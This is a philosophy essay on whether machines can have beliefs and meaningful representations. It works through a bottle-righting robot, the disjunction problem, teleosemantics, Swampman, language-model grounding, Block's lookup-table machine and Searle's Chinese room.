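### A shadow on the table

Late in the afternoon, an upright bottle casts a long shadow across the table, and the program classifies the shadow as a bottle on its side. Suppose that fallen bottles cause 90 of every 100 "on its side" records and shadows cause the other 10. Given such a record, the probability that the bottle is on its side is 0.9. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the record doesn't carry the information that the bottle is on its side. It does carry the information that the bottle is either on its side or casting a long shadow, because the probability of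 that is 1. If this is also what the record means, then the record is true even when a shadow caused it.

Any theory on which a state is about whatever causes it faces what Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joan sees a small fox and thinks there is a cat. If foxes can cause the thought, such a theory makes its content "a cat or a small fox", so her mistaken thought counts as true.

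Another problem is *distal content*. Bottles and shadows affect the record only by producing a certain pattern on the camera's sensor, so perhaps the record means only that this pattern is present. Shadows would then never make the record false either. McCarthy's thermostat has the same problem, since its state could mean "The sensor is too cold" as easily as "The room is too cold".

Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes under normal conditions should determine a record's content. At noon there are no long shadows, so only fallen bottles would cause the record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor asked why the record should keep its noon meaning at five o'clock, when shadows also cause it. The theory could just as consistently give the record a different meaning at each time of day. Choosing normal conditions also doesn't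 explain why the record is about the bottle rather than the sensor pattern, since the pattern causes the record at noon too.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer was that mistakes depend on correct cases in a way that correct cases don't depend on mistakes. On his theory, the robot's record means that a bottle is on its side if

1. it is a law that fallen bottles cause the record;
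2. anything else that causes the record, such as a shadow, does so only because fallen bottles do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, so it is not a matter of which link came first.

The robot seems at first to fit this account. A shadow can cause the program to record a fallen bottle because it looks like one. If fallen bottles stopped causing that record, shadows presumably would stop too. But fallen bottles would still cause it if a filter removed the shadows.

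But the hand-written program produces the record whenever it finds a long outline close to the horizontal. Suppose every bottle were replaced with a round flask, which has no such outline when it falls over. The shadow of a candlestick would still trigger the record. Fallen bottles and shadows both trigger it because of the outline, and neither's effect depends on the other's, so Fodor's conditions seem to make the record mean the outline. The engineer would no doubt then rewrite the program to suit the flasks, and shadows might stop triggering the record, but condition 3 excludes such later changes.

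A trained network has the same problem. Once it responds to the outline, it will keep doing so whatever shape bottles are now, and under Fodor's theory, how it came to respond makes no difference. If the robot had a second way to detect fallen bottles, such as a pressure mat, everything else would no longer depend on a single sensor pattern. But it wouldn't depend on bottles either, because each pattern would still trigger the record if the pattern's link to bottles were broken. The record might then have no meaning at all.

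Adams and Aizawa raised another objection in 1994, that electrodes in the brain could cause a thought about dogs whether or not dogs ever did. Engineers routinely do the equivalent in a computer when they type an entry such as "bottle 3 is on its side" straight into memory, which they could do even if no bottle had ever caused that entry. Condition 2 would then fail for almost anything a machine can store.

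### What the record is for

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanism that uses a representation. In her standard example, a frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and another mechanism responds by shooting out the tongue. Evolution preserved the tongue mechanism because it fed frogs, which it did only when there was food where the signal indicated. Millikan concludes that the signal means frog food is there. The signal is therefore false when a scrap of paper on a thread triggers it.

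In the robot, the vision program produces the record and the arm program uses it. A lift succeeds when a bottle is lying at the recorded location and fails when only a shadow is there. The arm also cannot pick up a pattern on a sensor. If success at lifting determines the record's content, the record means that bottle 3 is on its side. Excluding shadows from the content would answer the disjunction problem, and excluding sensor patterns would answer the problem of distal content.

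The theory works only if the arm program has a function, and Millikan derives functions from natural selection or learning. An engineer wrote this program by hand, intending it to lift bottles, so neither selection nor learning gave it a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of original intentionality can't rely on a designer's intentions, because it would then be explaining one intentional state by another. Feser (2010) describes Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. We say the doorbell has misled us only because people use doorbells to find out who is at the door. The hand-programmed sensor seems to be in the same position. Nicholas Shea, whose theory of this kind is more recent, allows a system to represent things because of what somebody designed it to do. That would let the robot's record be about a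 bottle and be mistaken, though the record would arguably depend on its designer as much as a shopping list depends on the shopper.

In a robot that learned from rewards for upright bottles, by contrast, the "on its side" state moves the arm because of what happened in training when bottles really were on their sides. Nobody needed to know which state it was or assign it a meaning.

The state's exact meaning still depends on the theory. Suppose training rewarded the arm for keeping the tablecloth dry and used only open bottles. Lifting a bottle helped because wine was about to spill, so on Millikan's theory the state might mean that wine is about to spill. Karen Neander holds that a sensory state represents what the system was selected to *respond* to. The camera responds to the bottle's position and can't detect a spill that hasn't happened, so for Neander the state would mean that a bottle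 is on its side. When a corked bottle falls over, the state is therefore false on the Millikan reading but true on Neander's. The arm does the same thing either way, so its behavior can't show which reading is right.

David Papineau starts from desires, which suits a machine with a goal store. On his view, a desire is about the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief is about the condition that would guarantee that actions based on it satisfy the desires it works with. The trained robot's goal would then be about upright bottles because training rewarded upright bottles, and its record would be about bottle 3 because a lift satisfies the goal only if bottle 3 has fallen. But the lift also succeeds only if the table doesn't collapse and the battery lasts. The record isn't about the table or the battery, so Papineau's formula needs some further condition to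 exclude them.

### Recruited because of what it indicates

Dretske came to think that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for error, because a state can fail at its function. He tested the idea against the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down, towards magnetic north, into mud that has little of the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. In that case the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske could find nothing to settle which function they have.

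In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents something definite only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Suppose a robot can learn to recognise fallen bottles from their outline, then from a thud and later from a wet patch. Its record can't mean a fixed list of sensor patterns, because the robot can keep adding to the list. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general condition, perhaps because it would exclude much of the perception that animals are born with. He still held that the kind of content that explains behaviour requires learning. In this kind of learning, a state that already indicates something comes to control a movement *because* it indicates that thing.

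This separates the two robots more clearly than Millikan's theory does. In the hand-programmed robot, the record also moves the arm because of what it indicates, but only because the engineer knew that the record was correlated with fallen bottles and wrote the program accordingly. In the trained robot, some state of the network happened to vary with fallen bottles, and movements made in that state earned rewards. Training strengthened the connection between the state and those movements because the state indicated fallen bottles, whether or not anybody had noticed that it did.

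Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, had already linked a belief's content to the information its structure developed to carry during learning. Fodor objected that this doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose all the robot's training took place at noon, when there were no long shadows. If a long shadow had fallen across the table on the last day, it would have produced the same state that bottles did, so we could equally say that the robot learned to detect bottles or shadows. Replying that the teacher meant it to learn about bottles would make the content depend on the teacher's intentions again.

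The objection is a good one against a network that learns from pictures labelled by a person, because only the label makes responding to a shadow wrong. But a robot that learns from the results of its own movements would have received no reward for reaching for a shadow on the last day of training, and the connection between the state and the arm would have weakened slightly, whatever the teacher had in mind. Fodor also complained that there is no clear point at which a creature stops learning and starts making mistakes, but an engineer can switch off a machine's training at a definite time.

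The engineer still chose the robot's reward. One could compare the robot to a sheepdog. Breeders did much to shape the dog's interest in sheep, yet nobody thinks its perception of a sheep is about a sheep only because a breeder says so. The comparison is imperfect because dogs' ancestors pursued prey before people bred them, and the robot has no similar history.

Philosophers have not settled on any of these repairs. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers, who said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The piece itself credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) objects to all three that some states may be wrong every time. If nothing is really coloured, for instance,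 our experiences of colour always mislead us in the same way. A robot could have a simpler version of this fault. If its camera placed every bottle two centimetres too far to the left and its arm always reached two centimetres too far to the right, it would lift bottles successfully. Its training would have favoured those records as they were, so it is hard to count them as mistaken on a theory based on success.

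### A machine with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as *Swampman*, goes home to Davidson's family and amuses his friends. Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. If content depends on history, he has no beliefs about anything, a conclusion many people cannot accept.

The equivalent for machines would be a power surge that leaves a blank memory chip with exactly the numbers in the trained robot's network. A new robot with this chip sets bottles upright from the first day. On Millikan's or Dretske's theory, the trained robot has a state about fallen bottles and the robot with this chip doesn't, although no engineer could find a difference between them. Ordinary copying is less of a problem for these theories. When a factory loads the trained network into a thousand robots,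 it passes on states that exist because of what they did in training, much as frogs pass on their visual systems.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition about Swampman is mistaken. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but there could never have been any, because water is H2O. If intentionality is similarly a matter of history, a Swampman with beliefs only seems possible. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleological theories, as he understands them, describe what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute them. Peter Schulte objects that if a theory allows for even one possible believer without the right history, it can't be describing what belief fundamentally is.

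Other philosophers explain content using functions that don't depend on history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's traits can have functions too. Hundertmark (2023) argues that such theories make content depend either too much on present circumstances or on history after all. In an online debate, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant would ascribe meaning to Swampman's thoughts because they still make sense as optimised to match the world. Another replies that this abandons teleosemantics, since nothing ever optimised those thoughts.

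Shea's view partly avoids this problem, because he also counts what a state has already done to keep its system going as a source of its function. If the owner keeps the lucky robot because it works, its states might soon acquire the functions they lacked at first. But if the robot grabs at a shadow on its first morning, most people would say it has made a mistake, while a purely historical theory implies that it hasn't.

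### Records that other people supply

A waiter could type "bottle 3 has no stopper" into the belief store with no input from the camera. People acquire many of their beliefs in a similar way. Block notes that someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle can later refer to him, even if they misunderstood most of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* associates Tyler Burge with a social form of externalism, the view that the content of a person's thoughts can depend on their community. If people's thoughts can get content this way, perhaps the stored states of a machine with no sensors can too.

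In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever defend an answer of this kind. Their example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, but this doesn't answer her question. With different training data, the same starting program could have learned to predict her politics or her favourite films.

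Cappelen and Dever argue that the meaning of SmartCredit's output depends on its causal history, which lies outside the network. SmartCredit's designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'. The argument builds on Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of uses leading to it. They think existing theories of this kind are modelled too closely on human speakers, and they look for more abstract versions that could also apply to a machine.

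This is a plausible account of why the score of 550 is about credit rather than films. It doesn't show that SmartCredit believes Lucie is a bad risk, and Cappelen and Dever set aside the question of whether a machine could have a mind. The assessors' scores also served as a teacher's labels, so someone could accept the whole history and still think the output has only derived intentionality.

Language models raise the question on a larger scale, because many have learned almost entirely from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives several replies to the claim that such models can't mean anything. Piantadosi and Hill argue that relations between concepts supply much of their meaning, and that a model can learn these relations from text. People understand the concepts of a quark and a prime number, for example, though few have perceived either. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a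 model may inherit reference from the people whose writing it learned from, just as we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. Pavlick thinks that studying the models' internal representations will settle more than thought experiments can. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

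Some of the disagreement is about what "grounding" means. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) distinguishes several kinds, including *referential* grounding, a connection to what a word is about, and *sensorimotor* grounding, a connection to perception and movement. A word can have referential grounding without sensorimotor grounding, since a person can refer to a distant galaxy without ever having seen it. The paper adds that if language models refer at all, they will do so through the relations between words.

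*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that large language models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected words to things by perceiving and acting, and the text they write reflects those connections. The models add no grounding, and can only lose some when they make things up. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad similarly distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses, from indirect grounding, through words. A description can teach someone what "zebra" means only if they can already recognize horses and stripes.

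A system can inherit a word's reference from other speakers without all of its intentionality being derived. A child who hears that Aristotle was Greek gets the name's reference from other people, but the belief is the child's own. So Mandelkern and Linzen could be right about reference whether a model believes nothing or a good deal. The robot can also check the waiter's entry against the bottle. When the arm reaches bottle 3 and the gripper touches a stopper, the program can delete the entry. In a database with no connection to the table, the same words stay until somebody who has looked at the bottle corrects them.

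## Whether the right behaviour is enough

An engineer who opened the bottle robot would find a record that the vision program changes and the arm program reads. Some philosophers think the robot could have beliefs and desires even if the engineer found no such record. On their view, to believe or want something is to behave, or be ready to behave, in a certain pattern, whatever produces that pattern.

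### Dispositions to act

People often fail to act on what they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but isn't willing to go shopping for one. Behavioural theories therefore appeal to *dispositions*, meaning what someone would do in various circumstances. Janet would get a mango if it were less trouble, and she has this disposition even if she never acts on it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

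In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone desires that P if they are disposed to do what would tend to bring P about, supposing that all their beliefs were true. Someone believes that P if they are disposed to do what would tend to satisfy their desires, supposing that P and their other beliefs were true. Because the beliefs are only supposed true, they can be mistaken. When glare makes the robot reach for a bottle that is already standing, the movement doesn't help, but it would have if the bottle had been on its side.

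Because each definition mentions the other state, more than one pair of states can fit the same behaviour. If the arm lifts bottle 3, the robot may believe that the bottle is on its side and want it upright. Or it may believe that the bottle is upright and that this movement will lay it down, and want it on its side. Stalnaker excludes pairs like the second by requiring that, under good conditions, a creature believes that P because P is the case. A fallen bottle in front of the camera makes the robot ready to lift, which favours the first pair. But this requirement still leaves open how the machine works inside.

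Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across, is also a problem for this definition. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) reports a version by Graham Oddie in which a malevolent demon has planted a chip in Radioman's brain. The chip makes him turn on any radio he believes he can reach and turn on. By Stalnaker's definition, he wants the radios on. Most people would say that he doesn't, perhaps because they care about what produces the disposition as well as the disposition itself.

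### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what the robot will do. From the *physical stance*, an engineer would follow the charges in its chips. From the *design stance*, the engineer would assume that the program works as intended and read the code. From the *intentional stance*, anyone can work out what the robot ought to believe, given what its camera has shown it, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They can then predict that it will act as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would.

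We can describe almost anything as having beliefs and desires. Dennett joked that a lectern might believe it stood at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there. We learn nothing from this description, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was. For Dennett, something has beliefs and desires only if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", a phrase that List quotes.

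Critics complained that this makes beliefs depend on the observer. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list, whether or not anybody has found it. Suppose a log records which of 16 bottles the robot reached for on each of 1,000 occasions. Each entry takes 4 bits, so the log takes 4,000. Someone who has the camera's images could describe the robot as wanting fallen bottles upright, starting with the nearest, and believing whatever the camera last showed. If that description predicts the right bottle 950 times, only the 50 exceptions need listing. Each takes 10 bits to identify the occasion and 4 to identify the bottle, so the exceptions take 700 bits, and stating the description takes a few hundred more.

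The word "believing" is useful here because a simpler rule, that the arm goes to the nearest fallen bottle, fails whenever somebody moves a bottle while the camera is turned away. Another observer might still prefer the simpler rule and accept more exceptions. Dennett allows that two such patterns may both be real, and he thinks no deeper fact would then settle what the robot believes.

### A conversation by lookup

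In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a machine that would behave well enough for any of these views but that, he argues, has no intelligence, meaning thought or reason. He starts from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. List expects that anything that does well in a suitable test of this sort will also be easy to interpret as an agent, so the example bears on Dennett's view too.

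Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it responds with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore leaves out the judge and considers the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

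The usual objections to behaviourism don't apply to the claim that this capacity is enough for intelligence. They rely on cases where behaviour doesn't match the mental state, such as a person who wants an ice cream but refuses one because she thinks it is axle grease, or a good actor who pretends to be in pain. But it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

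Block's machine holds a conversation by using recordings. Only so many characters can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team goes through them all and keeps those in which the machine's lines make sense. When the judge types something, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with the same words and prints the next line. The judge answers, and the machine finds a recording that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth.

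In a neater version, the recordings form a tree. The programmers write one reply to each thing the judge could type first, and each reply branches into everything the judge could type next. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imitate Block's aunt, whom he calls Aunt Bubbles in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. There, the machine, replying as her, tells a judge who asks about general relativity to ask her nephew, the professor. It tells a judge who types nonsense that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. Block compares the machine's intelligence to a toaster's in one paper and a jukebox's in the other.

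Such a table would be enormous. With 30 symbols, say 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks, there are 30^100, or about 5 × 10^147, strings of 100 characters, which is only a line or two of conversation. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the judge may type gibberish and the machine must have an answer. The tree is much smaller because it branches only when the judge types. If half the characters are the judge's, it needs about 30^50, or 7 × 10^73, branches. Block mentions roughly 10^1500 strings for a whole hour. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge about 50 messages of up to 500 characters. Even when he restricts these mainly to common words, the tree has more than 10^17,000 nodes, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

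Suppose the judge types that bottle 3 has fallen over and later asks whether the carpet is safe. The machine prints a warning that wine may be running onto the carpet. A person would give that warning because she believed the bottle had fallen, and the same belief would affect what she said about the tablecloth and who was to blame. The machine has a separate recorded reply for each topic, and another set for a judge who typed "the third bottle is lying down". Changing its reply about the carpet would not change its reply about the tablecloth. In the robot, however, changing one record affects everything the program does about bottle 3. So a database can give perfect answers about a bottle without any entry that works as a belief about it.

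A machine can use a lookup table without sharing the fault of Block's machine. The simplest version of the robot could choose its movements from a table with a row for each of its sixteen states, and its records would have the same function as before. Block's machine has no such records and looks up its replies using only the conversation so far.

Block claims only that one particular way of producing sensible replies is unintelligent. He does not require a machine to think as people do, a requirement that would be chauvinist in his own sense of the word.

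The example extends from talking to acting. Suppose a robot's camera takes pictures of 10 by 10 dots, each either black or white. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible pictures, and a finite number of sequences of them in an hour. A table listing a movement for every sequence could in principle make an arm stand bottles up as reliably as the original program does. This robot would have the same beliefs and desires as the original by both Stalnaker's and Dennett's definitions.

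### Too big to exist

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he allows 5 bits of information per word, or nearly 17 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He then assumes, very generously, that one bit could fit into a cube one Planck length (about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres) on each side. A table filling the universe, at the size he estimates, would cover less than 37 seconds of conversation, and one with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 of a second. Signals also have to cross the table in time for a reply, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. The limit falls to 18 seconds if the surface area of a region limits how much information it can store, as work on quantum gravity suggests.

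Block accepts that his machine may be physically impossible, but says this doesn't matter. He is attacking a definition, and a definition has to give the right answer in merely possible cases too. If a definition of "triangle" also covered some four-sided figure, it would be wrong even if nobody could ever draw the figure.

Shieber's result shows that sensible conversation is good evidence of something better than a lookup table, because anything in our universe that answers unpredictable questions sensibly for a minute must be doing more than retrieving recorded answers. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think this evidence was all Turing needed, because he was proposing a practical test and not a definition. But if conversation matters as evidence of what goes on inside a machine, then whether the machine thinks depends on what goes on inside it.

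Dennett answered Block in 1978 by proposing to count only systems that respond sensibly without a search that grows explosively. Block points out that this gives up the purely behavioural view, since it adds a condition on how the machine works. He also doubts that people would meet the condition, because our own methods may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes.

### Who did the thinking

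Block says that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. Someone might object that we could say this of every machine. Someone might also defend the behavioural view by saying that real thought lies behind the replies, though the programmers did that thinking earlier.

Block answers the objection by comparing programmers with parents. Skilful parents may do a lot to make a child intelligent, but the child's intelligence is its own. The same would be true of a machine whose makers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. But when the lookup machine prints a pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that point in that conversation.

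The programmers' role can't be the whole explanation, though. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the recordings had come together by a cosmic accident, in which case nobody would have thought of the replies. The machine is unintelligent because it processes information in such an elementary way.

McDermott imagines a different origin for the table. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Software can already rewrite programs to run faster with the same results, and enough rewriting could in principle turn the mind program into a table. McDermott argues that anyone who accepts that the original program has mental states should accept that the table has them too.

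He is right that we should compare a person with the whole table, not with the small program that searches it. But the rewriting guarantees only that the results stay the same. Chalmers's program, for example, works out whether a number is prime and then prints zero anyway. Software that sped it up would delete the test without changing the output. If beliefs depend on inner causes and effects, rewriting a program could delete its beliefs in the same way.

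*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that Block is wrong to think its inner processes show this. One difference between the machine's behaviour and a person's is that the machine's recordings eventually run out. People die too, but a person with unlimited memory and patience could perhaps talk for ever. Block's reply to objections of this kind is that to imagine such a person we must already separate her memory and motivation from whatever works out her answers, which a behaviourist can't do.

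### Useful descriptions and real states

Laukyte understands a machine's beliefs and desires in an "as if" sense, as heuristic devices. We can judge whether an action fits a piece of reasoning without asking how the machine arrived at it. For example, we can make sense of a thermostat as a rational agent if it warms a room that is colder than its setting, but not if it cools the room. Laukyte adds that making sense of the thermostat this way doesn't mean it wants anything.

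Block's machine doesn't count against the "as if" reading, because it does talk as if it had beliefs. This reading may be enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether an automated trading system kept to its instructions. But it can't show that a machine *realises* a belief, because it makes no claim about inner states. Dennett goes further than Laukyte, since he thinks the pattern is real. But he finds it in behaviour, which can have that pattern without a separate inner state for each belief.

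List defends a more realist reading. When discussing companies and states, he argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. List compares the intentional stance to a driving licence, which is evidence that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself. Some object that a computer is really only a mechanism. List replies that it can be described correctly at more than one level, both as electricity in chips and as running software.

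Unlike Dennett's definition, this reading allows for Block's example. Just as some people with driving licences can't drive, a machine that is easy to interpret might have no beliefs. We might well need to talk about beliefs to predict the replies of Block's machine, since nobody could read 10^1500 strings. But List's reason for attributing beliefs to it is provisional, and finding out how the machine works could defeat that reason.

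### Does List's test exclude the table?

List also asks which states control an action, using his idea of a difference-making cause. When a committee member raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote "yes" controls the movement, not the exact state of the member's neurons, because the arm would still have gone up if slightly different neurons had realised the same intention. The robot's record and its goal entry also pass this test.

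Block's machine passes List's test if the test is taken literally, even though every reply depends on an exact position in the tree. The machine is in *state F* when it is at any position that follows a remark by the judge, however worded, that bottle 3 has fallen, with no later remark that anyone has picked it up. If the machine had not been in F, it would have printed that the carpet was safe. If it had been at a different position in F, it would still have printed a warning, because the programmers made sure that the replies were sensible. So F meets both of List's conditions, while the exact position does not.

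To exclude it, we need to ask how the supposed beliefs affect one another. A person who believes that a bottle has fallen and has no stopper may come to believe that it is leaking, and the earlier beliefs help to cause the new one. Let *state G* be any position from which the machine replies as if the bottle were leaking. At a given moment, the machine may be in both F and G just by being at one point in the tree. Being in F then can't cause it to be in G, because there is only one state. For the same reason, the machine's supposed belief and desire can't combine to cause an action.

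Lewis's definitions require a belief and a desire to work together as causes, and Chalmers's account of implementation requires separate parts. Either requirement excludes the table. The extended robot meets both in a simple way, since its goal and records are separate and its program derives new records from old ones. So a claim that a machine realises a belief needs both List's realism and a requirement about inner structure that his test doesn't supply.

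A follower of Dennett may ask what we would say if a surgeon found a lookup table in a friend's head. We would probably go on explaining the friend's actions by her beliefs. Block isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work by lookup table, and concedes that he might then have to call his own machine intelligent. But we are unlikely to discover that they do. By Shieber's figures, a table a mile in radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would run out of replies in less than six seconds.

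## Searle's argument that programs and sensors do not produce meaning

Block's lookup machine seems to have no beliefs because of how it produces its replies, and a better-organised program would not have that problem. Searle meant his best-known argument to apply to every program, however its parts are organised. He also denied that adding a camera and an arm would help. If he is right, the bottle robot has no beliefs about bottles, and neither better software nor better sensors could give it any.

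### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most readers would say that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that such a program understands nothing.

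Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Somebody gives him two more batches and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script," "a story" and "questions," and they call the symbols he hands back "answers." After some practice, his answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

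The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whoever or whatever runs that program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program and still not understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle thinks a person could follow the rules, however sophisticated, without knowing what the symbols mean. He says programs have *syntax*, which is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no *semantics*, which is what the symbols are about. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) extends the conclusion from understanding Chinese to the whole mind. He argues that programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantics, and syntax alone is not enough for semantics, so a program alone is not enough for a mind.

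Searle argues against what he calls *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally has mental states because having them is only a matter of running the program. He does not object to *weak AI*, his term for using computers as tools to study the mind. He also accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his broader aim is to refute functionalism, and the argument counts especially against the version that treats minds as information-processing systems.

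Not every functionalist holds that version. The roles that defined the bottle robot's belief and desire involved a bottle in front of a camera and an arm that lifts it, which are not part of any program. So Searle's argument could refute strong AI without refuting an account based on those roles, unless he can also show that adding the camera and the arm makes no difference.

### Does the whole room understand?

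Many critics accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system does. In this *systems reply*, they compare the man to a computer's processor. The system also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the paper he uses for his working.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know that one of the Chinese words means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is now only a part of the man.

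This doesn't follow, because a part can do something that the whole person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's point that part of the brain may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although few of us could solve one. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality. Cole asks what would happen if the people outside asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't give Searle's height or say what he ate, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle.

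Cole's point challenges premise 1. A defender of strong AI can say that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, without saying that this mind belongs to whoever runs it. John Haugeland similarly objects that Searle is asking what it would be like to carry out the operations that make up somebody else's mind.

Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man might contain two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But his account of the Chinese subsystem describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the critics had already granted that the man doesn't understand them.

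Searle also objects that his critics simply insist that the system must understand. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough, he says, we would have to say that a stomach understands too. A functionalist can reply that no stomach has states that play the role of beliefs about restaurants. Still, Searle is right that his critics need a positive reason to think the system understands, beyond showing that the man's ignorance leaves the question open.

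In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett accuses Searle of misunderstanding the reply. He says the claim is only that the whole system has powers the man lacks, not that bits of paper give the man's brain new powers. Dennett had earlier made the general point by saying that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found that as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't.

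Searle applies the same argument to neural networks. He replaces the room with a gym full of English-speaking men who know no Chinese, each doing the work of one node or connection. One man could do all their calculations in sequence. Paul and Patricia Churchland answer such examples with an imaginary critic of the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and declares the theory false, but the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think our intuitions about such cases are a poor guide to what a much larger and differently organised system could do.

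### A man inside a robot

In the *robot reply*, the critics grant that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. Most people learn what one is by seeing, making or eating hamburgers, or by hearing about them from people who have. So the critics propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs to let it perceive things and act on them.

Searle first points out that anyone who proposes this already concedes that thinking is not only symbol manipulation, because they add causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this.

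Inside the bottle robot, Searle would receive a strip of paper with a row of digits on it. Following the rule book, he would look up the row in a list, erase the squiggle on card 3 and draw a squoggle there. Under another rule, he would send out a different row of digits whenever card 3 has a squoggle. The digits he received came from the camera, the squoggle is the record "bottle 3 is on its side", and the digits he sent out make the arm lift the bottle. He could do this all day without learning that there are any bottles. Searle concludes that neither he nor the robot has the relevant intentional states, and that the robot moves only because of its wiring and its program.

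Searle would have no belief about bottle 3, but his ignorance is weak evidence about what the robot's states are about, because we can explain the robot's movements without mentioning his beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers that it sees an old friend. If we telephoned Searle and asked him the same question in English, he would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo, nobody would hold Searle responsible for the damage.

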